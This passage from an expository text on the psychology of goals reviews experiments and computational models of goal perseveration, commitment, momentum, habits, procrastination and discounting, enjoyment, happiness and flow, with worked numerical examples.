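A goal may also keep influencing people after they have been told to pursue another. In an online experiment reported in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (2022), Sharp, Russek and colleagues had participants choose between two actions 160 times. Each action could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with probabilities that slowly changed. On some trials the goal was to get gold, which earned a point, and black had no effect. On others the goal was to avoid black, which took away a point, and gold had no effect. The current point values stayed on the screen while people chose. After each choice, participants saw the outcomes of both actions, so they didn't need to try an action just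 to learn about it.

Suppose the goal is to get gold, and the two actions have these chances:

| Action | Chance of gold | Chance of black | Worth under the current goal | Worth to someone still avoiding black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
| Second | 40% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |

The first action is better, but someone who still avoids black will choose the second.

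Participants adapted to the current goal, especially when it was to get gold, but black circles influenced them even when black was harmless. In a statistical analysis of trials where the goal had just changed, this persistent influence was 0.33 for avoiding black and 0.11 for seeking gold, though the effect for gold was too small to establish with confidence. Sharp and colleagues analysed 192 of the 248 people they recruited, mainly excluding those who seemed to misunderstand what the circles were worth. When they included everyone, the difference between avoiding and seeking was larger.

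These participants had the information in front of them, unlike the learner that never found out the shock had been disconnected. Sharp and colleagues suggest that the participants saved mental effort by not switching goals. A simulated player that always avoided black but sought gold only when instructed lost no more points than a fully flexible player, though it earned fewer. A model in which people sometimes forgot the current goal fitted the participants' choices less well.

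The result does not establish that avoiding black had become a goal in its own right. Participants had lost points for black on other trials and could lose them again on the next one. Sharp and colleagues also mention that cues for punishment may capture attention involuntarily. Participants may also have brought their own goals to the task. Migó and Treadway (2026), in *What's the Goal?*, point out that one person may try to maximise reward while another tries to avoid errors or embarrassment. This difference in goals could then be mistaken for a difference in how they learn.

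Sharp and colleagues found a possible link between persistent avoidance and chronic worry, but only after adjusting for other symptoms and ways of choosing. The link was no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction for multiple tests.

### Staying with a chosen goal

Persistence is sometimes the best choice, so researchers need to know what someone who only wanted the most reward would do. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as quickly as possible. After they had set off, a seemingly random disturbance moved them closer to the other target. Switching would have been quicker, but they typically kept going towards the first.

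This could be an example of the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because they don't want to waste what they have already invested, but people also tend to stick with goals they haven't yet invested in. Holton and colleagues review a 2022 experiment by Chu and Schulz, in which children and adults chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned the costs before choosing and others only afterwards. Those who learned afterwards tended to keep their choice, even though they had not yet put any work into it.

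In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), participants made gradual progress towards a goal and repeatedly decided whether to continue or give up their progress for something better. The values of the current goal and the alternatives changed independently. Suppose the current goal is worth 10 and the alternative 8, after allowing for the progress a switch would lose. If the current goal falls by 3 or the alternative rises by 3, the alternative is ahead by 1, so someone maximising reward should respond equally to both changes. Participants responded more when their own goal got worse than when the alternatives improved, and they increasingly ignored improvements in the alternatives as they progressed.

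More committed participants were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives, which suggests they gave the alternatives less attention. Brain scans of 30 people and tests of 26 patients with brain lesions led the researchers to argue that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, drives this commitment. A person can therefore miss a better reward because their goal affects what they notice, which makes it harder to explain behaviour by listing the rewards available.

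### Progress and momentum

In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) used a game in which people collected sets of seven cat, hat or car tokens. A complete set earned ten points towards a cash bonus, and an incomplete one earned nothing. In a typical block of 30 rounds, the card for one kind of token produced it 80% of the time, while the cards for the other two worked 20% of the time. In the next block, a different kind became the easiest to get. Players knew that the chances had changed, and they kept all their tokens.

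Suppose a player has five cats and two hats when cats drop to 20% and hats rise to 80%. The two missing cats will take 2/0.2 = 10 rounds on average, while the five missing hats will take 5/0.8 = 6.25, so the player should switch to hats. With six cats, the last one would take only 5 rounds on average, so the player should finish the cats first. Aenugu and O'Doherty therefore compared people with a simulated player that looked ahead and preferred whichever set it expected to finish soonest. In about 40% of rounds, the simulated player would not choose the set with the most progress. In those rounds, people more often chose the set with the most progress. They also completed fewer sets than the simulated player.

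Some of the difference could have arisen because players didn't know the new chances. In another version, the experimenters told players the chances in each block, such as 80% and 20%, but not which token was the easy one. Players did better and persisted less, but they still persisted more than the simulated player.

Aenugu and O'Doherty propose that people value a goal by its momentum, which is the fraction completed multiplied by the recent speed of progress. Just after the change in the example, the player's speed estimates are out of date. Those estimates give cats a momentum of about 5/7 × 0.8 = 0.57 and hats about 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the player continues with cats until repeated failures lower the estimate for cats.

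In their learning rule, the prediction error is

δ = γ × new value of the goal − old value of the goal

The usual term r for outside reward is missing, because no points arrive until the set is complete. If we set the speed to 0.8 and γ to 0.95, and leave out a separate adjustment for each goal, a token that takes a set from three to four gives an error of about 0.09, and a failed draw at three gives about −0.02. Progress towards the goal thus provides its own learning signal, much like the shrinking distance to a set point in Juechems and Summerfield's theory.

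A further experiment used sets of four, six and eight tokens to separate momentum from looking ahead. A player with two of four cats and six of eight cars needs two more tokens to complete either set, but the cars are 75% complete and the cats only 50%. The momentum model again fitted people's choices better than the rival models did. All the models allowed for a simple tendency to repeat choices, but that tendency would not explain why players often went back to a nearly complete set after leaving it.

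The fit does not prove that progress felt rewarding, and the players were still working for money. It also does not rule out reward learning as the source of such persistence. In simulations, going by momentum worked almost as well as looking ahead when the chances changed gradually, but it did worse when they suddenly reversed, as they did in the game. A learner in a world of mostly gradual change could therefore earn nearly as much by going by momentum, with less calculation.

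### Attempts to train habits in people

If reward mainly strengthened whatever action came before it, enough practice should turn a person's actions into habits. This has been surprisingly hard to demonstrate. Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training had this effect, but three other research groups failed to reproduce it. One of them, Sanne de Wit's group, reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) and noted that evidence in humans is scarce, whereas many studies have found the effect in rats.

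*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had more success inducing habits, using a phone game that participants played in everyday life. Longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But those who engaged more with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and received more rewards. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour rather than habit, contrary to the usual expectation. The usual measure of model-free learning may therefore not capture the process that produces habits.

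Another game, in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, produced inflexible responses in a single session of about an hour. The experimenters had to exclude about half of the participants from the first version. Adding a small penalty for wrong responses reduced exclusions to about 30% but made the effect of long training slightly less reliable. Nobody has yet compared the results with other habit tests or with people's habits in daily life.

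The failures are evidence against a crude reward-first account in which rewards simply stamp in actions. They fit the middle claim better, because people with a model of the task can stop as soon as the outcome becomes worthless. However, a habit may have formed in some of these experiments and gone undetected, because adults can deliberately hold back a practised response when told that an outcome no longer counts. An hour of practice in the laboratory is also very little compared with years of locking the same front door.

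### Adults who already have goals

Everyone in the adult experiments already had goals, such as earning money or course credit, and many years of experience in following instructions. The experimenters could therefore observe people adopting a goal, choosing between goals or refusing to give one up, but not forming a goal for the first time. The learning experiment introduced new patterns as signs of success, but its students already understood what it means to succeed at a task.

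Experiments with children come closer to answering the question. Chu and Schulz's results suggest that commitment to a chosen goal does not depend on an adult's experience of long projects. Molinaro and Collins also describe experiments in which children fetched objects from a room. When they simply had to get the objects, they did so efficiently. When the experimenters asked them to do it playfully, they added unnecessary steps, such as following patterns on the floor. The children seem to have invented small goals of their own, although nobody offered a reward for keeping to the pattern. But they may have enjoyed the challenge or wanted to please the experimenters by playing as asked.

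Children also often work out what an adult is trying to achieve and do it in their own way, instead of copying each movement. This shows that they can adopt the adult's goal, not only copy the adult's behaviour. We can't tell from this whether earlier approval taught them to do so, because children old enough for these tasks have already received a lot of approval.

Testing babies could get closer to the origin of goal-directed behaviour. An experimenter could give a baby a toy that plays a tune when she pushes a handle one way and lights up when she pushes it the other. After she had learned both, the experimenter could play the tune until she lost interest, then switch off both effects and watch which way she pushed. If she now favoured the light, she would be acting for an outcome she had discovered through play, without instruction. The tune and the light would have to interest her in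 the first place, so even this test would begin with an innate or previously learned reward.

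## Procrastination as a product of reward, effort and delay

Procrastination is delay against one's own intention. A student means to start an essay on Monday, but that evening she tidies her room instead, although she still wants to finish the essay. If she had planned all along to write it the night before it was due, and was content with that plan, she would be starting late but not procrastinating. *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* (Le Bouc and Pessiglione, 2022) similarly describes procrastination as voluntary and unnecessary delay despite possible harm, and cites estimates that it affects about 70% of students and up to 20% of adults.

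This kind of procrastination is a test for reward-first accounts. The student represents the finished essay, knows how to produce it and wants it, yet she doesn't start. If goals motivate through learned values, these accounts must explain how the essay's value can be high enough for her to form the intention but too low for her to act on it. Byrnes could say that the thought of starting has negative valence, but this doesn't explain why she felt differently when she made the plan. Most explanations appeal to the delay before the reward.

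### Rewards in the distance

Psychologists and economists often describe the effect of delay with a hyperbolic formula:

V = R/(1 + kD)

V is the present value of a reward R that arrives after D days, and k measures impatience. Suppose a good mark is worth 100 to the student, k is 0.25 per day, and she could spend this evening on a pastime worth 20. The table also shows exponential discounting from the earlier formula for return, with γ at 0.9 per day.

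| Days until the mark | Value with hyperbolic discounting | Value with exponential discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| 16 | 20 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 50 | 65.6 |

The mark is worth more than the pastime only in the last 16 days with hyperbolic discounting, and only in the last 15 with exponential discounting. Both formulas therefore explain why someone might start late, but neither column shows a broken resolution.

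### Why people break their resolutions

In *Procrastination* (2010), Ainslie argues that people who procrastinate temporarily prefer to put off something unpleasant, and would choose differently if they decided further in advance. To demonstrate such a reversal, a researcher has to keep the time between the two outcomes constant and change only how far ahead the person chooses. In the table above, the pastime is instead always available immediately while the mark gets closer, so the mark's relative value would rise for anyone who discounts the future.

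Suppose instead that going to a party worth 20 would cost the student a reward of 100 that comes 20 days after the party.

| When she chooses | Party, hyperbolic | Later reward, hyperbolic | Party, exponential | Later reward, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the party | 2.4 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 day before | 16 | 16 | 18 | 10.9 |
| On the night | 20 | 16.7 | 20 | 12.2 |

For a month, the student who discounts hyperbolically intends to stay at home, but she changes her mind on the last day. The student who discounts exponentially prefers the party from the beginning, so she never acts against an intention. In this example, hyperbolic discounting lets a single reward function produce both the resolution and the failure to keep it.

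Ainslie found only one experiment that met all his criteria for a preference reversal involving unpleasant outcomes. Marvin Deluty and colleagues (1983) let rats avoid a five-second electric shock by accepting a half-second shock a few seconds earlier. The rats rarely accepted the brief shock when it would come immediately. When it was still 20 to 60 seconds away, they accepted it at least half the time, and in some conditions 80% to 95% of the time. They also committed themselves to the brief shock in advance, but only while it was distant. Rats cannot make resolutions in words, so preferences can reverse without a human conflict of conscience.

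The result is a problem for the simple learning rule described earlier. That rule multiplies value by the same γ at every step, so it discounts exponentially and would not produce this kind of reversal. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, argue that hyperbolic discounting can be a reasonable response to hazards that might prevent a reward from arriving. Suppose a promised reward is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 20% chance of disappearing each day. Waiting one day reduces the chance of getting it by 10%. Waiting an eleventh day reduces it by only about 2%, because a reward that has survived for ten days is probably the safe kind. A learner that kept track of this uncertainty could discount distant days less steeply than near ones.

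Ainslie also uses hyperbolic discounting to explain willpower. He proposes that people treat today's choice as a precedent for later ones, so that a whole series of rewards depends on it. Suppose the student will face the same choice three times, 20 days apart. On the night of the first party, going to all three is worth 20 + 3.3 + 1.8 = 25.1, while staying at home each time is worth 16.7 + 9.1 + 6.3 = 32.1. So although she would rather go out when she considers only that night, she would rather stay at home when she considers the whole series. But going tonight and staying at home thereafter is worth even more, 35.4, so she will look for an excuse that applies only to tonight. Each such excuse she accepts gives her less reason to expect that she will stay at home next time.

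Ainslie cites experiments with people and rats in which grouping choices into a series made the larger, later rewards more attractive. He has weaker evidence that people treat a single choice as a precedent, and relies partly on thought experiments to support that claim. If he is right, an agent that can predict its own future choices could resist temptation without the separate kind of intention that Bratman defends.

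### Effort that looks smaller tomorrow

So far, the examples have treated work and pleasure as alternatives. But a student with weeks to spare can enjoy herself tonight and still get the mark by working later, so she also has to compare the costs of working on different days. Le Bouc and Pessiglione propose that people discount effort more steeply than reward. Suppose a task brings a reward of 50 as soon as it is finished and takes effort worth 30. With daily discount rates of 0.05 for reward and 0.5 for effort, the net value of doing it after d days is

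50/(1 + 0.05d) − 30/(1 + 0.5d)

| When she does the task | Reward | Effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Tomorrow | 47.6 | 20 | 27.6 |
| In 2 days | 45.5 | 15 | 30.5 |
| In 4 days | 41.7 | 10 | 31.7 |
| In 10 days | 33.3 | 5 | 28.3 |

Today the student's best plan is to do the task in four days, and if she follows that plan, she finishes it then. But if she compares the options again on the fourth day, the effort is immediate once more, and waiting another four days looks best.

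In Le Bouc and Pessiglione's model, a person compares doing the task now with doing it on each remaining day before the deadline. The choice is partly random, so she might start on any day, but she becomes more likely to start as fewer days remain, and is certain to start on the last day. Without a deadline, she may never start. The model can also explain why people put off tasks with immediate rewards, such as using a gift voucher, which is difficult to explain by a delay in the reward.

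People do not always prefer unpleasant things to happen later. In a pilot experiment with eight people, Le Bouc and Pessiglione gave each effort a fixed date, and participants showed no consistent preference for the later one. Other participants, who were given a deadline and could choose when to make the effort, preferred more time. Dread may explain the difference. In Tannira and Bettencourt's analysis, waiting for something bad is itself unpleasant. If delaying a dental appointment by a day makes it seem 1.5 units less unpleasant but adds 2 units of worry, going today is less unpleasant overall.

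### Evidence from a semester of work

In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) studied psychology students at New York University who had to take part in seven hours of research during a 109-day semester to get course credit. There were plenty of sessions to choose from and no reward for finishing early. They used the university's records to calculate each student's mean completion day, the average of the days on which the student completed each half hour of research. If two students both finished on day 100, one who had done half the work on day 10 would have a mean of 55, while one who had done it all on day 100 would have a mean of 100.

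After the semester, the students made 51 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, and one of their choices could determine a real bonus. Judging by their choices, a 30-day delay reduced a reward's value by about 1% for the most patient student and 88% for the least patient. An 88% loss corresponds to a k of about 0.25, so the student in the first example is as impatient as the least patient student in the sample. With a k of 0.01, the good mark would be worth 48 even 109 days in advance, and would always be worth more than the pastime.

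Among the 84 students in the main analysis, those who discounted more steeply tended to work later. Discounting had a correlation of 0.28 with mean completion day, so it could account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation between students on that measure. Its correlations with finishing day and with a procrastination questionnaire were both 0.21 and not statistically significant. Zhang and Ma suggest that mean completion day is a more sensitive measure, but the difference between 0.28 and 0.21 is too small to establish that in a sample of this size.

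The sample also left out students who did fewer than seven hours, some of whom may have procrastinated most, and those who continued after meeting the requirement. The students' mean completion day averaged 49.6, slightly before the middle of the semester. The records didn't show when students had intended to work, and some of those who worked late may have planned to. However, students with later mean completion days tended to say they had procrastinated more, with a correlation of 0.68. Zhang and Ma also mention a possible common cause. Someone to whom a month feels very long may think there is plenty of time to do the work, and may also dislike waiting a month for money.

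### Evidence from paperwork

Le Bouc and Pessiglione measured effort discounting separately. Participants made hypothetical choices between rewards, such as five pieces of sushi now or ten in a week, and between efforts, such as sit-ups now or later. In another task, 43 people chose whether to do something effortful for a reward that day or the next, believing that they would return to the laboratory. They then took home ten administrative forms, including one for renewing a passport, and had 30 days to complete them before they could be paid. The analysis of delay at home excluded six people who never returned the forms.

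Both in the laboratory and at home, people who discounted effort more steeply delayed more, while their discounting of reward had no clear effect. Statistical models that included discount rates for reward, effort and punishment, along with age and gender, accounted for 24% of the variation in delay in the laboratory and 22% at home. These figures are probably too high, because with five predictors and so few people, even irrelevant predictors would account for 12% to 14% on average. A standard correction reduces the figures to about 14% and 9%. Le Bouc and Pessiglione also warn that their sample may be too small to capture the full range of differences in procrastination.

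They also tested their account of daily decisions without adjusting the discount rates to fit the delays. It explained the delays better than a model in which people chose a date once and kept to it, but the correlation between predicted and actual delays was only 0.29, which again corresponds to about 8% of the differences. Procrastination in the laboratory was also only weakly correlated with procrastination at home, at 0.25.

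The two studies' tasks gave rewards at different times, which may explain why reward discounting seemed to matter in only one of them. Students received credit at the end of the semester however early they worked, so discounting it steeply gave them less reason to begin. The people with forms expected payment as soon as they finished, so discounting it steeply should have encouraged them to finish sooner. Effort discounting, which Zhang and Ma did not measure, could also explain some of their result. In Le Bouc and Pessiglione's experiment, people who discounted reward steeply tended to discount effort steeply too, though this relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

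### Different kinds of delay

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, use a broader definition of procrastination and divide it into three types. They simulated one possible cause of each, using the New York requirement as their model.

| Type of delay | Simulated cause |
|---|---|
| Keeping to a plan that leaves too little time | Discounting a reward that comes at the deadline |
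| Delaying despite an intention to act earlier | Discounting effort more steeply than reward |
| Not committing to a time | Waiting for a more interesting research session |

Only the second type clearly involves acting against an intention. In one simulation, an agent discounted rewards by 10% and effort by 50% for each week of delay. In the first week, it planned to start two weeks later. When that week arrived, it postponed the start by another two weeks, and it kept doing this until the deadline was close. These repeated delays disappeared when the reward for each unit of work was large enough.

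In the simulation of waiting, interesting sessions had a 5% chance of becoming available each week. An agent that did not discount the future delayed work to wait for them, while one that did took the dull sessions straight away. If some real students were also waiting for something better, the overall correlation between discounting and late work would be weaker.

Chebolu and Dayan compared their simulations with the records of 173 students, including many whom Zhang and Ma had excluded. The students' progress fell into eight patterns, such as finishing early, working steadily and doing most of the work near the deadline. The simulations resembled these patterns, but the comparison was by eye, and several causes could produce the same pattern. In *Now or later*, they fitted a later model to the students' progress and identified discounting, effort and efficacy (the chance that an attempt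 to work succeeds) as important causes of delay. The discount rates inferred from students' work also correlated with their choices about money and with their questionnaire answers on impulsivity and procrastination. These correlations are stronger evidence than the visual resemblance, because the choices and answers were separate from the work records.

### Learning the wrong values

In all these models, people calculate correctly from their own preferences. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Understanding Procrastination* (Feng, Nagase and Morita, 2021) explores the possibility that people have learned the wrong values. Its simulated student completes assignments in four steps. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, finishing gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.85. The student has to keep working during the school term, but can work or wait at each step during the vacation.

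The student represents each stage by a single number that reflects how close the stage is to the finish when the student works without a break. It estimates the value of a stage by multiplying this number by a learned weight. The estimate cannot separately represent the remaining effort, so the start of an assignment seems better than it is. The following table gives the values at the start if the weight is 1.

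| Choice at the start | True value, if the student works without further delay | Student's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work now | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Wait one step | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The student wrongly thinks waiting is better than working. A lower weight would make waiting look better still, because it would reduce the estimated benefit of moving forward but not the effort of a step. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, procrastination got worse as the vacation went on.

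The student has the same reward and discount rate as one that would work without delay, but it represents the task differently. A history of reward alone therefore does not determine whether a learner will act on a goal. This supports the middle claim's emphasis on a model of the world, and adds that an oversimplified representation can interfere with a goal the learner has already been rewarded for reaching. But Feng and colleagues did not test their explanation on real students, and it is unclear how many people make this mistake.

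### A pathway that holds back starting

The models also assume that a person who judges a task worth doing now will start it. An experiment on macaques by Oh and colleagues, published in *Current Biology* in 2026, suggests that judging and starting may be partly separate. According to Kyoto University's *Why It Is So Hard to Get Started on an Unpleasant Task*, the monkeys could earn water in one task, while in another the reward came with an unpleasant puff of air to the face. A cue indicated which to expect, and the monkeys could choose whether to start. They usually started when they expected only water, but often held back when they expected the air puff.

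The researchers then used a drug to weaken the connection from the ventral striatum to the ventral pallidum, another region involved in motivation. The monkeys became much more willing to start the air-puff task. Their behaviour in the water-only task and their ability to judge rewards and punishments barely changed. It therefore seems unlikely that the drug simply made them more active or made them forget how unpleasant the air puff was.

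The experiment involved only two monkeys, both male, according to Nautilus' *Why Finding Motivation Is Often Such a Struggle*. The ventral striatum as a whole also does not act as a brake. *Functional Heterogeneity within the Primate Ventral Striatum for Motivational Regulation* found that temporarily inactivating its front part made macaques less active, while inactivating its back part led to behaviour resembling compulsions. The effect in Oh and colleagues' experiment may therefore be specific to one connection. According to Scientific American's *Why Your Brain Puts Off Doing Unpleasant Tasks*, Ken-ichi Amemori, who led the research, warned that weakening this brake too much might encourage unsafe risks.

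The monkeys were not necessarily procrastinating, since a monkey that refuses a drink because of an air puff may have decided that the drink isn't worth it, with no intention of starting later. To link the pathway more closely to procrastination, researchers would need to let monkeys choose between the same air puff now and later, then see whether weakening the pathway made them less likely to put it off. If it did, models would need both the net value of a task and a separate threshold for starting to predict when an animal begins, and unpleasant expectations could raise that threshold.

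### Bad moods and fear of failure

Some psychologists think that people procrastinate mainly to escape bad feelings. A student who feels anxious when she opens her essay can close it and feel better at once. Fear of failure can have the same effect even if the essay is short and interesting. She can put the essay off for either reason without misjudging how long the work will take or caring too little about the mark.

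Reward-first accounts can include both as special cases. The anxiety is an immediate punishment for opening the essay, and the relief strengthens the tendency to close it, just as escaping an expected shock strengthened the use of a door in the earlier example. Le Bouc and Pessiglione note that their participants' ratings of effort may already reflect emotional responses to the tasks, so a bad mood would be one of the factors that lower a task's value in their formula.

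Fear of failure becomes a rival explanation if it predicts something different. Le Bouc and Pessiglione's participants were less likely to put off a task when the reward was larger, and larger rewards also removed the repeated delays in Chebolu and Dayan's simulations. But a student who is afraid of failing might delay longer when an exam matters more, because failure would also be worse. If the expected pain of failure were added to the reward account's formula, the formula could then fit either result. To predict which result will occur, researchers would have to measure the student's fear before raising the stakes.

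The available studies provide little evidence about this case because their tasks were fairly easy. Chebolu and Dayan acknowledge that anxiety and feelings of inadequacy are more likely with challenging work, such as preparing a public talk. Le Bouc and Pessiglione found that people's discounting of punishments, such as mild electric shocks or losing their phone for some hours, did not predict how long they delayed. This is slight evidence against the idea that procrastination is a general tendency to put off anything unpleasant, but a task like filling in a passport form is unlikely to make people afraid of failing.

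## Enjoyment and what it does to the pursuit of goals

Enjoyment might keep a student writing her essay once she has started, just as anxiety can keep her from opening it. A reward-first account could treat enjoyment as the reward. On this account, a girl enjoys playing the violin, the enjoyment strengthens whatever led to it, and playing well becomes her goal. But her enjoyment might reflect how well she is doing at a goal she already has, in which case it couldn't explain where the goal came from.

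### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. The two usually go together, so experimenters have to change one and see whether the other follows. They measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward or how quickly it approaches it. They measure liking by the animal's facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

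In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. The rats stopped eating and would have starved if the experimenters had not fed them through a tube. But when sugar water reached their mouths, they licked their lips as usual. They also learned to react with disgust to a sweet taste that the experimenters had paired with illness.

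Peciña and colleagues (2003) found the opposite imbalance in mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet reward more readily than normal mice, but their facial expressions showed no more liking for it. Opioid drugs can increase liking. Rats injected with them in a small part of the ventral striatum lick their lips more at the same sugar. *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a book chapter on suffering and machine learning, likewise concludes that opioids probably produce most of the feeling of pleasure, while dopamine has more to do with selecting actions.

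Berridge's experiments measure reactions such as lip-licking, which don't prove that an animal feels anything. They still matter for reward-first accounts, because "reward" can mean either wanting something or enjoying it. If dopamine is the main teaching signal, as the standard view holds, an animal could come to want something more without enjoying it more. The salt-deprived rats approached their lever before they had ever found intense salt pleasant. However, the rats without dopamine had eaten and enjoyed food all their lives, so that experiment doesn't show that they could have come to want food without ever liking it.

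### Happiness and expectations

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) studied how rewards affect people's feelings by asking 26 people in a brain scanner to make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. Every two or three rounds, participants moved a cursor to show how happy they were at that moment. On average they turned an initial £20 into £28.51, but they did not become happier. Their average rating went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change that could easily be due to chance.

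The model that best explained the ratings has four parts:

happiness = baseline + a × certain rewards + b × expected winnings + c × prediction errors

Certain rewards are the amounts a person took instead of gambling. Expected winnings are the average payouts of the gambles they chose, and a prediction error is the difference between what a gamble paid and that average. The model adds up each quantity over all past rounds, after multiplying each round's value by a forgetting factor once for every round that has passed since. This factor averaged 0.61, so a reward from five rounds ago had about 8% of its original effect.

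Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the experiment with 50 people. On a 100-point scale, the participants' average weights were 14 points per euro of certain reward, 6 per euro of expected winnings and 15 per euro of prediction error. A euro of prediction error therefore had 2.5 times the effect of a euro of expected winnings.

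| What happens | Money received | Immediate effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a certain €1 | €1 | +14 |
| Gambles on €0 or €1 and gets €1 | €1 | 3 + 7.5 = +10.5 |
| Gambles on €1 or €2 and gets €1 | €1 | 9 − 7.5 = +1.5 |
| Gambles on €0 or €1 and gets nothing | €0 | 3 − 7.5 = −4.5 |

The lack of a link between happiness and total earnings does not show that expectations matter, because a person who forgot old rewards would also not get happier as their earnings grew. The evidence for expectations comes from comparing models. In a further experiment with 21 people, Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of about half the gambles. A model with prediction errors explained a median of 43% of the variation in each person's happiness ratings, a modest improvement on the 39% for a model that used the size of the gamble's payout instead. But when the researchers separated the two parts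 of the prediction error, a higher payout raised happiness and a higher expectation lowered it, as the theory requires. Expecting a good result also made people happier before they knew the outcome, and even when they never learned it.

Participants might have been rating their success rather than their feelings. To check, Rutledge and colleagues kept the current earnings on the screen for another 22 people, and the last ten rounds still accounted for the link between earnings and final happiness. They also put a shorter version in a smartphone app, where 18,420 unpaid people played for points and gave more than 200,000 ratings. When the researchers divided these players into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group.

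Vanhasbroeck and colleagues confirmed the weights but not the claim that this model is better than its rivals. Several models did about equally well. The original model best described only 26% of participants, while a model without expectations best described 20%. They also note that the model applies only to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, which are rare in everyday life.

Later experiments suggest that happiness depends on more than unexpected money. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. The prize for each car was random and visible in advance, so the only thing to learn was how often each car won. If someone thinks a car has a 30% chance of winning and it wins, the error in their estimate is 0.7, whatever the prize. Participants considered the prize when they chose,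 but these errors explained their happiness better than errors that included the size of the prize.

Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on what is relevant to learning. Another explanation is that participants had made winning the race their goal, and were pleased to reach it whatever it paid. Their happiness also did not behave exactly like a learning signal. When the better car changed every 20 races, people relied more on recent results when choosing a car, but those results did not affect their happiness correspondingly more.

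Success at a task can also improve people's mood when it earns them nothing. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, participants' happiness depended both on their winnings and on how well they did on a test of skill that didn't affect their pay. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that getting a different outcome from someone else made people less happy on average, even when their own was better.

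Momentary happiness therefore seems to depend less on how much reward someone receives than on how things are going compared with what they expected or were trying to do. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes that mood is useful because it reflects the combined effect of recent surprises, and so can indicate whether a situation is getting better or worse. A girl whose playing improves faster than she expected would enjoy practising, and would enjoy it less once she expected the improvement, though under the model she would still take some pleasure in rewards she fully expected. These studies did not test whether such happiness made people keep going, so they cannot show that it builds goals.

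### Flow

People sometimes become so immersed in an activity that they continue for its own sake, a state psychologists call flow. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose that flow depends on how much a person can learn about the end they want, such as winning a prize, from whether they achieve the means, such as hitting a bullseye. Flow should be strongest when the person is very uncertain before the throw whether they will win the prize and completely certain after it.

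The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the end before − average uncertainty about it after

Researchers measure uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Melnikoff and colleagues used a game in which players press a key to hit a tile before it disappears, and a hit changes their chance of a ten-cent jackpot. Suppose a player hits half the tiles and wins the jackpot after 90% of hits and 10% of misses. Before each tile, the chance of a jackpot is 50%, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the player has hit or missed, the chance is either 90% or 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the result has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

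| Tiles hit | Jackpot after a hit | Jackpot after a miss | Information | Average earnings per tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits | 5 cents |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 5 cents |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 5 cents |
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits | 8 cents |

According to the theory, the third game is more absorbing than the fourth, although it pays less and the player fails more often.

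The experimenters secretly controlled the success rate by making some tiles disappear after a quarter of a second, too fast for almost anyone, and others after three quarters of a second, which is easy. In two experiments with 365 and 249 people, players reported more flow in games with more information, regardless of average earnings. In the second experiment, they also responded faster and more consistently in these games. They did not rate the more informative games as clearly more enjoyable, but they chose them more often when asked which game they would rather play again.

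A third experiment added punishment. In one game a miss cost nothing, in another it always cost two cents, and in a third it cost two cents half the time. The third game had the most information, because players who missed didn't know whether they would lose money until the tile changed colour. It also produced the most flow, although players earned less on average than in the game without penalties. They enjoyed it more than the game that penalised every miss, and at least as much as the one without penalties. In a fourth experiment, the information had no such effect on people who only watched the game.

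Finally, 397 people played two traditional games against a computer. Rock, Paper, Scissors has 1.58 bits of information, while Odds vs. Evens, in which players try to make the sum of two numbers odd or even, has 1 bit. Players found Rock, Paper, Scissors more absorbing and more enjoyable, although it paid them less on average. Like the game with occasional penalties, it also has more possible moves and results than the game it was compared with, so variety might explain part of both findings.

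If Melnikoff and colleagues are right, reward doesn't have to be large, frequent or better than expected for people to become absorbed in getting it. They suggest that flow helps people learn which actions lead to the outcomes they want. That knowledge is part of goal-directed action, so flow could help a learner build the model that the middle claim requires. But the theory starts with an outcome that someone already wants, such as a win on a slot machine (the paper's example of a highly informative activity), and flow does not make that outcome worth wanting.

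### Boredom and fatigue as opportunity costs

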